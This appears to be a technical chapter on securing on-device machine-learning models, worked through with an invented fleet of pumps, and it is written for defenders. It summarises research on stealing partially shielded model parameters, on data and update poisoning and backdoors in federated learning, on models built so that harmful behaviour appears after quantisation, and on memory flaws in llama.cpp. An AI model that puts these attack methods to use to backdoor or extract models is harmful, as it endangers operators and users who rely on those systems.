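Device-bound encryption uses a key that works only on one device, so a copy of that device's storage cannot be read elsewhere. Isolated execution runs code in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the system that other software cannot read or change. Attestation proves to a server which software the device is running. The server sends a random number, and the device signs it together with a fingerprint of its software. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old proof. If the fingerprint is on the approved list, the server releases keys or data.

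Small chips can provide most of this protection. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) protects a 76 KB model on a microcontroller board with 64 KB of secure memory and 192 KB of ordinary memory. The model did not fit in the secure memory, and running it there would also have put 34,865 lines of code beside the device's keys, which a bug could then expose. VECODI instead runs the model in ordinary memory and has a small secure program lock that memory against all other software. This needs only 1,523 lines of secure code and added 0.83 milliseconds to an inference of 1,161 milliseconds.

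The times below come from that board or are estimates based on it.

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost for a pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware root of trust | Software that replaces the first program or its key | Flaws in the fixed program, which nobody can patch | A suitable chip, and a secure way to install keys at the factory |
| Secure boot | Altered firmware at startup | Break-ins through flaws in genuine firmware | Up to half a second per signature |
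| Signed model and settings | A replaced model or a changed threshold | A bad model that the company signed; changes in memory after the check | Up to half a second per signature |
| Encryption bound to the device | Reading the model from copied storage | Copying it from memory after decryption | About 0.15 seconds to decrypt and load 80 KB, and a separate key for every pump |
| Isolated execution | Other software that reads or changes the running model | Power measurements, deliberate bit flips and flaws in the secure code | A suitable chip, and under 1 millisecond per inference |
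| Attestation | A server that trusts altered software | False readings, and changes after the proof | About 0.23 seconds to sign, and a longer message |

Ordinary attestation shows only what software is installed. VECODI also proves that the approved code read the sensor, ran the right model and produced this particular result. But if someone has loosened the pump's sensor, the reading will be wrong and the proof will still be valid. Kiri and colleagues also do not consider physical attacks such as power measurements and induced faults, which matter for a pump in an unlocked shed.

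For the pumps, the length of the proof may be a bigger problem than the computing time. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, which would lengthen the 21-byte daily message to 85 bytes, but the slowest radio setting allows only 51. A 16-byte authentication code would fit, but the pump and the server would have to share a secret key to compute and check it. Anyone who broke into the server could then forge messages from every pump.

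### Shielding only part of a model

Larger models are harder to protect in a phone's TEE, which usually cannot use the graphics processor. Running a whole model there can be up to 50 times slower, so many designers shield only the part they consider most sensitive and run the rest outside.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested five versions of partial shielding. The attacker trained a substitute model using the exposed part and a limited number of the original model's answers. This substitute was 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as one trained against a fully shielded model. With no shielding, it was 4.24 times as accurate, so partial shielding gave very little protection.

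The reason is that companies often start from a public model and adjust it with private data. The attacker can download the same public model and use it to fill in the hidden layers. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, TEESlice, leaves the public model unchanged outside the TEE. Engineers train small additional pieces on private data and keep all of them inside. In their tests, this protected the model as effectively as full shielding, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partial methods and no loss of accuracy. TEESlice has to be planned before training, so it can't simply be added to a finished model.

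Other designers send all the heavy arithmetic to the graphics processor but disguise the parameters first. Early methods multiplied each column of a parameter table by a secret number and shuffled the columns. This hides less than it seems to. Suppose a public column is (3, 4), private training changes it to (3.1, 4.0), and the disguise doubles it to (6.2, 8.0). The column still points in almost the same direction as the public one, so an attacker can match the two. *Game of Arrows*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, used this to break five methods and proposed a replacement called ArrowCloak:

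disguised column = *p* × original column + *q* × *v*

The secret numbers *p* and *q* differ for each column, but the secret vector *v* is the same for all of them. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) estimated the direction of *v* from all the columns together, removed it, and matched what remained to the public model. They rebuilt classifiers that gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs, without querying the protected model.

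Using more secret vectors protects the model better. With 512 of them, a copied two-way text classifier agreed with the original only 48% of the time, no better than chance. But the TEE then has to do much more work to undo the disguise, which the method was meant to avoid.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, then showed that one attack works on ArrowCloak and several other published disguises. They propose a stronger disguise, which reduced the accuracy of stolen copies to about what an attacker could reach from the model's answers alone. They tested it only against their existing attack and do not claim it is secure in general. As with image filters, a defence needs testing against an attack designed for it. Another shortcut, preparing the masking noise in advance, also failed, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial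 TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls it a fundamental flaw.

The critics have the better evidence so far, but most of these attacks rely on a public starting model. A company can deny attackers that help by training its network from scratch on private data. The attack on noise prepared in advance is an exception, because it combines information from several queries. Newer hardware may end the dispute by shielding whole models at reasonable speed, although Liu and colleagues note that mature support on graphics processors is mostly limited to recent Nvidia server chips.

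The pumps can avoid the problem because their model is small enough to encrypt in full. VECODI was measured with only the last three layers encrypted, an arrangement similar to one Zhang and colleagues found weak, but it can also encrypt a whole model. The pump's 80 KB network would fit in the board's 192 KB of ordinary memory, provided the device first computes its features and clears the 98 KB vibration recording.

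### When the owner is not trusted with the model

The pump company owns both the model and the devices. Suppose it also licenses a larger diagnostic model from a supplier and runs it on its gateways. The supplier wants to keep the parameters secret from the company, and the company wants to know that the supplier's files are safe.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) describes a design in which a server releases the model's parameters only after receiving evidence about both the gateway and the files. Attestation shows that the gateway is running approved software. Provenance, a signed record of where a file came from and how it was built, shows that the model is the intended one. Without both checks, an approved gateway could load a poisoned model, or a genuine model could run on a compromised gateway.

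Microsoft recommends treating access as a lease that expires unless the gateway sends fresh evidence. If a site can lose its outside link for two days, a 24-hour lease would stop the diagnostic model during the outage. A seven-day lease would keep it running, but a thief could use a stolen gateway for up to a week. Ending the lease also does not recover parameters that someone has already copied.

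The protection must also cover the whole path to the graphics processor, or the gateway's owner could read the parameters on the way. Microsoft's post includes no measurements of speed or resistance to attack, so it is useful as a checklist but not as evidence that a particular product works.

### One update for the pump fleet

Suppose the pumps run version 7 of the model and the company wants to install version 8.

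1. An engineer takes the exact compressed file that passed the release test and computes its hash, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The engineer writes a short manifest with the version number, the hash, the file size and the hardware generations that can use it.
3. Two people approve the release, and a signing device that is not connected to the internet signs the manifest. The private key never leaves this device.
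4. Each pump receives the manifest first. With its signature, it is about 120 bytes long. The pump checks the signature with the public key in its protected memory, then checks that the hardware matches and that 8 is higher than its stored version number. If any check fails, it refuses the update before spending energy on the full download.
5. The pump saves the model in spare memory, computes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.
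6. The pump runs the new model on its two stored test inputs. If both answers are right, it switches to version 8 and raises its stored number to 8.
7. The next daily message reports the version, so the company can see which pumps still run the old one.

Suppose an attacker sends the pump an old model, version 5, which missed one type of bearing failure. The company signed version 5, so the signature is valid and the hash matches. The pump refuses it only because 5 is lower than the stored version number. That number must therefore be kept in memory that ordinary software cannot change and that only allows increases. If version 8 turns out to be faulty, the company can sign the old parameters again as version 9.

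The signature protects the file however it is delivered. Under the 1% transmission limit, sending 80 KB takes about three hours at the fast radio setting and three days at the slow one. A gateway can broadcast the file to all its pumps, or a technician can bring it on a laptop, and neither needs the signing key. If the file is also encrypted, the company can broadcast the same encrypted copy to every pump and send each one the decryption key in a short message that only that pump can read.

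Anyone who steals the private signing key can send a malicious model to all 10,000 pumps. Each pump should therefore hold a second public key. The company stores the matching private key elsewhere and uses it only to replace the first key.

### Flaws in the program that runs the model

A signed model can still run on faulty software. llama.cpp is an open-source program that runs language models on local computers and phones, and many other products are built on it. At the DEF CON 34 security conference in August 2026, researchers from the security company Cyera presented ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes errors in how the program manages memory when it reads model files, serves requests over a network and runs inside Android apps.

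One type of error is a use-after-free, in which a program releases a piece of memory but keeps using it. By then the memory may contain an attacker's data. In the Android sample code, this could happen if a user closed a chat while the model was still working. Tokarev and Itach exploited the error to run their own code with the app's permissions. The project replaced the sample in December 2025, but dozens of other projects had copied it.

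A similar flaw affected the network server, but only if the operator had turned on an option that unloads an idle model. In about one attempt in 100, the researchers could control the address the server read data from, but they did not turn this into a full takeover.

The slow repairs are at least as worrying. Tokarev and Itach reported the first flaw in July 2025, and the project closed several reports without a fix. Five of the ten vulnerabilities were still unpatched on 1 June 2026, so the researchers published their own patches. The project had been faster in 2024, when it fixed an earlier group of flaws in six days, according to Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*. A company that depends on such software needs a plan for when no official fix arrives.

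CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-34159* describes another flaw from the same year, in the part of llama.cpp that divides work between computers. Anyone who could reach its network port could take control without a password. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and the project has fixed it. *Security Advisory* (2026), posted to the oss-security mailing list, reports further errors in the code that reads model files. A model file from a stranger therefore deserves the same caution as a program from a stranger, even if it contains only numbers.

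The pumps' microcontrollers do not run llama.cpp, but a technician's tablet or a gateway might. Tokarev and Itach advise operators to require a login, which the server does not do by default, and to leave the unloading option off wherever untrusted users can send requests. Signing the model would not protect against the server flaw, because an attacker triggers the flaw with ordinary requests.

### Suppliers, credentials and old devices

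When someone announces a flaw like these, the company first has to find out which devices contain the affected version. The Canadian Centre recommends keeping a software bill of materials, which lists every component and its version, and a similar list that records where each model came from. For the pumps, the lists should include the converter, the sensor drivers and the training data for each model version. With up-to-date lists, an engineer can find every affected tablet in minutes instead of asking each site.

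The company should check third-party models before signing them. A supplier's signature identifies who supplied the file but doesn't show that the model is safe. A model can also be built so that its harmful behaviour appears only after quantisation, so the company should run its own release test on the quantised version. It should first open unfamiliar files on a computer that holds no keys or customer data.

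Each device also needs its own credentials, the keys or passwords it uses to identify itself. The Canadian Centre advises against permanent credentials written into firmware and recommends short-lived ones that a server renews automatically. A pump that connects once a day would need credentials that last seven days rather than an hour, so that it could miss several messages and still identify itself. The server can still block a stolen pump at once.

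At the end of a pump's life, the company can use cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key so that the encrypted model and data become unreadable. This works only if the device encrypted everything from the start and no other copy of the key exists, so each pump needs its own key. Gateways need particular care because they may store messages and credentials for a whole site. A lost device may never reconnect to receive an erase command, so the company should revoke its credentials on the server as soon as someone reports it missing.

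## Training across devices when some send bad data

A valid signature shows that the company approved a model, but the model may still have learned from bad data. This is harder to prevent when the model is trained on the devices. Federated learning trains one shared model from updates that many devices compute, while each device keeps its raw data. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for phones.

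### When central training is enough

McMahan and colleagues list three properties of a problem suited to training across devices. Data from real devices should be clearly better than anything the company could collect elsewhere. The data should be private, or large compared with the model. The labels should come naturally from use. A phone keyboard has all three properties, and its labels come from typing: the next word a person types is the right answer for a model that predicts it.

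The pumps don't supply enough labelled data, because the correct label is known only when a technician opens the pump. The radio is also too slow. Sending 80 KB takes hours or days, so 100 rounds of training would take between two weeks and ten months.

Central training on recordings that technicians bring back is therefore enough for the invented company. According to *Federated Learning in Chemical Engineering* (2024), central training is also often more accurate and is a good choice where computing power is plentiful and privacy matters less.

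Now suppose that the company rents its pumps to 200 customers, each at a different site, and that many of them refuse to let recordings leave the building because the recordings show when the factory is running. When technicians open a pump, they copy its recordings to the site's gateway by cable and enter what they found. The gateways have an ordinary internet connection and enough computing power to train a small network. Federated learning makes sense here if it works better than training separately at each site.

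*Privacy-preserving federated prediction of pain intensity change based on multi-center survey data* (2024) uses a sensible test for this. The federated model must be significantly more accurate than models trained at single sites and should come close to one trained on all the data together. The pump company could make the second comparison using only data from customers who agree to share it. That comparison should include sites that have never had a failure, whose recordings are all "healthy". *Comparative assessment of federated and centralized machine learning* (2022) studies the awkward case where each device has examples of only one class.

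### Federated averaging

Training runs in rounds:

1. The server sends the current model to a random selection of sites.
2. Each selected site trains the model on its own recordings, usually in several passes. Each step changes the parameters *w* to *w* − η × (gradient of the loss), where η sets the size of the step.
3. Site *k* sends back its new parameters *w*ₖ and the number of recordings it used, *n*ₖ.
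4. The server takes a weighted average, where *n* is the total number of recordings at the selected sites:

new *w* = sum over sites of (*n*ₖ / *n*) × *w*ₖ

Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50. Site A has 100 recordings and returns 0.60, site B has 300 and returns 0.52, and site C has 100 and returns 0.30. The new value is (100 × 0.60 + 300 × 0.52 + 100 × 0.30) / 500 = 0.492.

Whether averaging two neural networks produces a working one can depend on their starting parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on 600 examples each. The average performed badly when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. In federated averaging, every device starts each round from the same parameters. Because each device does more training between messages,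 the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than sending one gradient step at a time.

A weakness of the formula is that the server has to trust the *n*ₖ each site reports. If site C claims 10,000 recordings instead of 100, its weight rises from 20% to 96%, and the new value becomes 0.31. A cap on *n*ₖ would prevent this. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) found in *Back to the Drawing Board* that limiting how much data each device may contribute was also a very effective defence against deliberately mislabelled data.

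### Unusual, broken or hostile

When a company splits training across its own servers, engineers can look at all the data. Belgoumri and colleagues point out that this makes quality problems fairly easy to detect, and that engineers can't do it in federated learning. The server receives only numbers such as 0.30. Site C might have sent that value because it pumps syrup, because its sensors are loose or because someone has broken into its gateway.

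| Problem | Example at one site | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | A technician enters worn bearings as healthy | Teaches the model to miss worn bearings |
| Broken sensors | Loose mountings double the vibration readings | Teaches it that strong vibration is normal |
| Stale update | A gateway returns after a month offline with changes to an old model | Pulls the model back towards the old version |
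| Data poisoning | Someone relabels failing pumps on purpose | Much like wrong labels, but chosen to do harm |
| Update poisoning | An intruder edits the parameters before the gateway sends them | Can be any numbers at all |
| Backdoor | An attacker trains the model to answer "healthy" whenever a rare vibration pattern appears | Almost normal, except on that pattern |

An attacker can plant a backdoor through either the training data or the model update. Backdoors are hard to find because the model gives normal results in any test that lacks the secret pattern that triggers them. Other poisoning often wears off. Wingarz and colleagues explain that a model can recover once the bad updates stop, so an attacker has to stay active until late in training.

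A server can reject stale updates by checking which model version they started from. But if it always drops late updates, the model will learn mostly from sites with good connections. For the other problems, Sen and Dasgupta consider it inherently difficult to tell honest variation from manipulation without seeing the data.

### Averages that tolerate bad updates

Suppose five sites propose changes to one parameter of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −20. The mean is −3.2, so one site has reversed the direction of learning. The median, or middle value, is 1.0. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other three, is 0.97. The server repeats the chosen calculation for every parameter in the network.

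Krum compares whole updates instead. If the server expects at most *m* bad updates among *n*, it gives each update a score:

score = sum of squared distances to its *n* − *m* − 2 nearest neighbours

Krum keeps the update with the lowest score. With *n* = 5 and *m* = 1, each update has two neighbours. The updates of 1.0 each score 0² + 0.1² = 0.01, and the update of −20 scores about 878, so Krum picks 1.0. A variant called Multi-Krum picks several updates this way and averages them.

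Norm clipping keeps every update but shrinks the long ones. If an update's length exceeds a limit τ, the server multiplies it by τ / length. With τ = 1.5, the −20 update becomes −1.5 and the mean is 0.5, which has the right sign but is half the right size.

The next table adds two cases. In one, a second site also sends −20. In the other, every site sends a genuine value, but one site pumps syrup and its value is −2.

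| Rule | One bad site | Two bad sites | One honest syrup site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.2 | −7.4 | 0.4 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 0.97 | −6.0 | 0.97 |
| Krum, set for one bad site | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clipping at 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum each assume a limit on the number of bad sites. The median needs fewer than half the sites to be bad. The trimmed mean can handle only as many bad sites as the number of values it drops at each end. Krum's guarantee requires *n* > 2*m* + 2, where *n* is the number of sites and *m* the number of bad ones. With five sites, the guarantee covers only one bad site, so Krum's good result with two was luck. Clipping doesn't assume a particular number, but each extra bad site adds to the damage, and the clipping threshold has to suit the size of honest updates.

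In the syrup case, the plain mean gives the right answer, while the median, trimmed mean and Krum all leave out the syrup site. If that happens every round, the shared model never learns about syrup. Clipping still gives the site some influence.

Differences between honest sites also make attacks harder to detect. If three honest sites send 0, 1 and 3 and two attackers both send −2, Krum picks −2 because the attackers' updates are closer to each other than the honest sites' updates are. The Little Is Enough attack exploits the same weakness by sending the average of the honest updates plus a multiple of their standard deviation, so it can do more harm when honest updates vary more.

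Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on small photographs spread unevenly over 1,000 simulated devices. Plain averaging, the trimmed mean and clipping all reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%, presumably because it uses only one device's update in each round.

### How many devices can an attacker control?

Researchers disagree about how serious poisoning is, mainly because some assume the attacker controls a share of the devices hundreds or thousands of times larger than others assume.

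*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) describes an attack called PoisonedFL, tested with one fake device for every five genuine ones. The attack used no information about the genuine devices' data or the server's defence. In earlier attacks, the changes often cancelled out because the fake devices pushed a parameter up in one round and down in the next. PoisonedFL picks one random direction and pushes the model that way in every round, but pushes less hard if the server seems to be filtering it out. It defeated eight defences and in many cases reduced the model to random guessing.

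*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack that needs no coordination between compromised devices. Each device uses how much the shared model moves between rounds to estimate how large a change it can make without being detected. The table gives results for handwritten digits with 20% of devices compromised.

| Rule on the server | Accuracy without an attack | Points lost under attack |
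|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.0% | 81.4 |
| Median | 94.6% | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 15.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 12.5 |
| SignGuard | 95.3% | 81.2 |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 79.2 |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 7.4 |

SignGuard and FLAME are newer and more elaborate than the median, but here they were hardly better than no defence. They and three other defences failed with only 5% of devices compromised. FLTrust did best because the server keeps a small clean dataset, computes its own update from it and gives less weight to updates that point in a different direction. In each of the eight main tests, this attack lowered FLTrust's score by less than 9 points. Mouri and colleagues object that a federated server should not hold any client data. That objection matters for private messages, but the pump company could use recordings from its own test rig.

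Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, argue that such large shares of compromised devices are unrealistic. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. They consider 0.1% a practical upper limit for an attacker who can corrupt only the data, and 0.01% for one who breaks into phones and edits the model updates. They add that anyone able to do more could make money more easily from stolen passwords or ransomware.

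When very few devices are compromised, selecting devices at random protects the model. If the server picks 50 phones per round and 0.01% of all phones are compromised, only about 0.5% of rounds include a compromised phone (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰). If 20% are compromised, almost every round includes at least one.

The paper's results for plain averaging are less reassuring than its conclusion that the method is "highly robust". When 0.01% of devices sent poisoned updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on photographs and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. The loss for handwritten characters is 10 points in the paper's introduction but about 2 in its results section. The evidence for simple defences is much stronger. With clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack using a practical share of devices reduced accuracy by more than about 1 point. Even when 0.1% of devices sent poisoned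 updates for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with clipping and did not fall with the other two.

These tests covered attacks on overall accuracy. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. In their tests, the server picked ten of 100 devices per round and combined their updates by plain averaging, with 1–10% of the devices malicious. The devices had different data, speeds and connections. The researchers measured attack success over the last tenth of training rather than only in the final round.

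Backdoors that had almost always worked under ideal conditions became unreliable. On hospital records, one attack kept working while three others mostly failed. On shopping records, an attack succeeded at one proportion of malicious devices, but accuracy on ordinary inputs also collapsed, which an operator would notice. On photographs and text, several backdoors still worked well.

To support their case, Chen and colleagues calculate that an attack has a 0.001% chance of lasting five rounds in a row, because each device has a 10% chance of being selected in each round. This figure is correct only for a single malicious device. If ten of the 100 devices are malicious, at least one takes part in about two-thirds of rounds, and the chance of this happening five rounds in a row is about 13%.

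For a service with a billion phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues have the better argument about attacks on overall accuracy, as long as the server at least uses clipping. Many systems may not, since only three of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer an aggregation rule designed to resist poisoning.

The argument is much weaker for the 200 pump sites. A single site is 0.5% of the total, above both "practical" limits, and with so few sites the server would probably use all of them in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider small groups of organisations, and argue that contracts and professional maintenance make poisoned updates unlikely. That is plausible for banks, but a gateway in a pump shed may be covered by a contract and still not be professionally maintained.

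Accidents can also affect far more devices than an attacker could. One bad batch of sensors might skew the data at 20% of sites at once, all in the same direction. So the company has good reason to cap *n*ₖ, clip updates and compare them with an update from its test rig, even if it expects no attack. Its release test would catch an 80-point loss of accuracy. A 3-point loss is harder to notice because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, nobody knows how accurate the model would otherwise have been.

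### What an update reveals

Keeping the recordings on site doesn't keep everything in them private. Take a model that multiplies each feature *x*ᵢ by a weight, adds a constant and turns the sum into a probability *p*. If a site trains on one recording with the right answer *y* (1 for failing, 0 for healthy), the gradients are

gradient for weight *i* = (*p* − *y*) × *x*ᵢ

gradient for the constant = *p* − *y*

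Dividing one by the other gives *x*ᵢ exactly. For example, if the gradients are −1.05 and −0.7, the feature is 1.5. McMahan and colleagues similarly warned in 2016 that if a language model has one input for each word, the nonzero gradients show which words the person typed.

With many recordings and a deeper network, the values mix and simple division no longer works. An attacker can instead start with invented inputs and adjust them until they produce the same gradients. Wingarz and colleagues report that this sometimes recovers images pixel by pixel. Other attacks reveal whether a known record was in the training data and which participant it came from. An attacker can identify the participant because that participant's model usually has the lowest error on the record.

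### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. In a simple version, each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A, B and C have updates of 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, and the secrets are 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 30 for B and C:

A sends 1.0 + 50 + 20 = 71.0

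B sends 0.9 − 50 + 30 = −19.1

C sends 1.1 − 20 − 30 = −48.9

The total is 3.0, the same as without the secrets. Real protocols use much larger random numbers and still work when a device drops out. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, report that Google runs such a protocol with thousands of phones per round and models with millions of parameters. It protects against a server that follows the protocol but tries to work out individual updates from what it receives. A dishonest operator could fill a round with fake devices and one real one, then subtract the fake updates from the total to get the real device's update.

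The sum can still reveal something about one participant, especially if the others' data are predictable. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one participant's data and any set of results *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) in *S*) + δ

A small ε means that the finished model would be much the same without any one participant. At ε = 1, taking part can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. Daly and colleagues report ε values from 0.994 to 13.69 for more than thirty Gboard language models. At 13.69 the factor is about 880,000, so the formal guarantee is very weak.

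The usual method clips each update to a maximum length τ, adds up the updates and adds noise proportional to τ to the total. This suits large fleets because the noise in the average shrinks as the number of devices grows. Suppose τ = 1.5 and the noise on each parameter's total has a standard deviation of 1.5. The noise in the average is then 0.0003 per parameter with 5,000 phones and 0.0075 with 200 sites. An update of length 1.5 spread evenly over the pump network's 80,000 parameters changes each by only 0.0053, so with 200 sites the noise in a single round would be larger than that change. The company would need many more rounds, less noise or a smaller model.

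*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) explains that either each device adds so much noise that the model performs worse, or everyone has to trust the operator to add it. Google tried having each phone add a little noise under secure aggregation for a feature that selects text on Android, but Daly and colleagues say the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee.

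### Checking updates that nobody can see

Secure aggregation hides bad updates as well as private ones. If C sends a poisoned −20 instead of 1.1, its message becomes −70.0. The server receives 71.0, −19.1 and −70.0, which add up to −18.1. That total is clearly wrong, but any of the three sites could be responsible. The median of the messages, −19.1, is meaningless because it still includes the secret numbers.

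One compromise is for the server to split the 200 sites into 20 groups of ten, compute a secure total for each group and take the median of the totals. This gives each site less privacy, because its contribution is combined with nine others instead of 199. The defence is also weaker, because ten bad sites, only 5% of all sites, would spoil half the totals if each were in a different group.

Cryptographic proofs make the grouping unnecessary. In RoFL, which Hidde Lycklama and colleagues published in 2023, each device proves that its update's length is within an agreed limit without revealing the update. This would stop the update of −20, but not a harmful update of normal length.

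A third approach uses trusted execution environments, the isolated hardware described earlier, on the server. Devices encrypt what they send, and the hardware releases the keys only to programs that the devices have approved. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) combines this hardware with a new secure aggregation protocol, so privacy does not depend on either alone.

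*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports that Google now trains Gboard models on a system where phones upload encrypted data under a policy that limits which programs may process it. Outsiders can inspect public logs of those programs, which lets them check the differential privacy guarantee for the first time. The models also now train faster and are more accurate, with a smaller ε, meaning a stronger privacy guarantee.

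An approved program inside the hardware could also clip updates, take a median or compare each update with a trusted reference, without showing any of them to the operator. This is probably the most promising way to get both privacy and protection against bad data, but the published gains for Gboard are in privacy, speed and accuracy, not resistance to poisoning. The approach also depends on the hardware being secure. Daly and colleagues warn that a flaw in it, or information leaking from it while it runs, could expose private data even if everything else works.

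## Monitoring devices after deployment

Once the pumps are running, the company has almost no labels to measure the network's accuracy, and it learns about a missed failure only when a pump breaks down. Ordinary software monitoring does not measure accuracy either. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that a model's performance can decline while processor and memory use stay normal.

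### A daily record in 51 bytes

The company therefore has to watch indirect signs. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends collecting hashes of the firmware and model, attestation results, sensor health, inference counts, confidence and latency. On a server this is easy. On the slowest radio setting, the invented pumps' daily message can grow from 21 bytes to 51 at most. This proposed record just fits:

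| Item | Bytes | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Score, two temperatures, root-mean-square vibration, battery voltage | 20 | A failing pump, a bad sensor or new conditions |
| Results of the sensor checks | 1 | A sensor fault |
| Day of the measurement | 2 | A late, missing or replayed message |
| Vibration in four frequency bands | 4 | A new liquid, a new speed or a loose mounting |
| Distance from the training data, computed from the network's internal features | 1 | An unfamiliar input |
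| Score from a second, simpler model | 1 | A case that at least one model gets wrong |
| Inference time | 1 | Different software or a struggling chip |
| Chip temperature | 1 | Overheating |
| First part of a hash of the firmware, model and settings | 4 | A failed update or a changed threshold |
| Authentication code | 16 | A forged or altered message |

The second model could be a weighted sum of the vibration and temperature readings. It will be less accurate than the network, but a sudden rise in disagreement between the two is still informative. But if both models learned from the same recordings, they may make the same mistakes.

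The hash works well for detecting failed updates but poorly for detecting a skilled intruder, who can make the pump send the expected value. A full attestation proof is too long for this message, so the pump could send one separately once a month.

The Canadian Centre also advises that devices store signed logs while the connection is down and send them later. It suggests acting immediately on serious events, such as a failed integrity check, and reviewing minor anomalies later, so that staff aren't overwhelmed by alerts.

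Even 51 bytes a day can reveal something about a customer's business. The vibration values show which days a factory was running, and the frequency bands might show when it changed product. The Canadian Centre recommends mapping where such data goes, then minimising, aggregating or anonymising it where possible. Removing the pump's identity would make the record useless to a technician, so it is better for the gateway to keep individual records on site and send the cloud only counts, such as how many pumps fall into each of 20 vibration ranges. The cloud can still test for drift, but finding the pump responsible requires access to the gateway.

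The company should also set a date for deleting the records. Thirteen months is a reasonable limit, because comparing this winter with last winter takes a little over a year of records.

### Drift tests and SafeML

A drift test compares recent readings with a reference sample from a period when the model worked well. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of reference readings at or below *x*, and *G*(*x*) the same share for recent readings. Plotted against *x*, each gives a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance *D* is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. For samples of *n* and *m* independent readings, the test reports a difference at significance level α if

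*D* > √(−ln(α/2) / 2) × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

With 200 readings in each sample and α = 5%, the limit is 1.358 × 0.1 = 0.136. At this α, the test raises an alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

Other distances use the same curves in different ways:

| Distance | How to compute it | What it is good at finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | The largest gap | A shift in the middle of the range |
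| Kuiper | The largest gap in each direction, added together | A change in spread |
| Cramér–von Mises | The squared gaps, added up over the range | Small gaps across much of the range |
| Anderson–Darling | The same, with more weight on the extremes | A change in rare high or low values |
| Wasserstein | The area between the curves | Large movements, even of a few readings |

Suppose 5% of the vibration readings jump from 1 unit to 11. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is at most 0.05, however big the jump. The Wasserstein distance is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and it would double if the jump doubled.

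*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) uses these distances to monitor a model. Before deployment, a program stores the curve of each feature for each class, for example the vibration of healthy pumps. After deployment, the device collects a batch of unlabelled inputs, groups them by the class the model predicts, and compares their curves with the stored ones. The system keeps using the model if the distance is small, and switches to another method or asks a person if it is large.

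The distance can also be used to estimate a classifier's accuracy, but the estimates were worst for a failing classifier, where they mattered most. On one artificial dataset, the estimates for four good classifiers were reasonably close to their true accuracy. The fifth classifier's accuracy fell as low as 51%, little better than chance, but the five SafeML distances gave estimates between 76% and 99%.

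The user also has to choose a batch size and a limit. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) tried to choose both systematically in a driving simulator. A statistical power calculation gave a minimum of 91 samples, which they raised to 120, or four seconds of driving. They took their starting limit from the distance between the training data and the test inputs that the model got wrong, then raised it in small steps. This gave a usable limit for every distance measure they tried except Kolmogorov–Smirnov. The test was easy, because the method only had to distinguish batches in which every answer was wrong from batches that were 80% right. Even so, the method did much worse with a more dangerous driving style.

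*Q-SafeML* (2025) reports that setting the limit was still a problem three years later. The method has nevertheless been extended to time series and regression, and cited in a German standard on the uncertainty of machine learning, according to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025).

### False alarms across 10,000 pumps

Each pump makes one recording a day, so collecting a sample of 200 takes 200 days. If the cloud tests every pump daily at the 5% level, comparing its latest 200 values with 200 older ones, about 500 healthy pumps will be over the limit on an average day. Most will be the same pumps as the day before, because successive samples share 199 of their 200 values.

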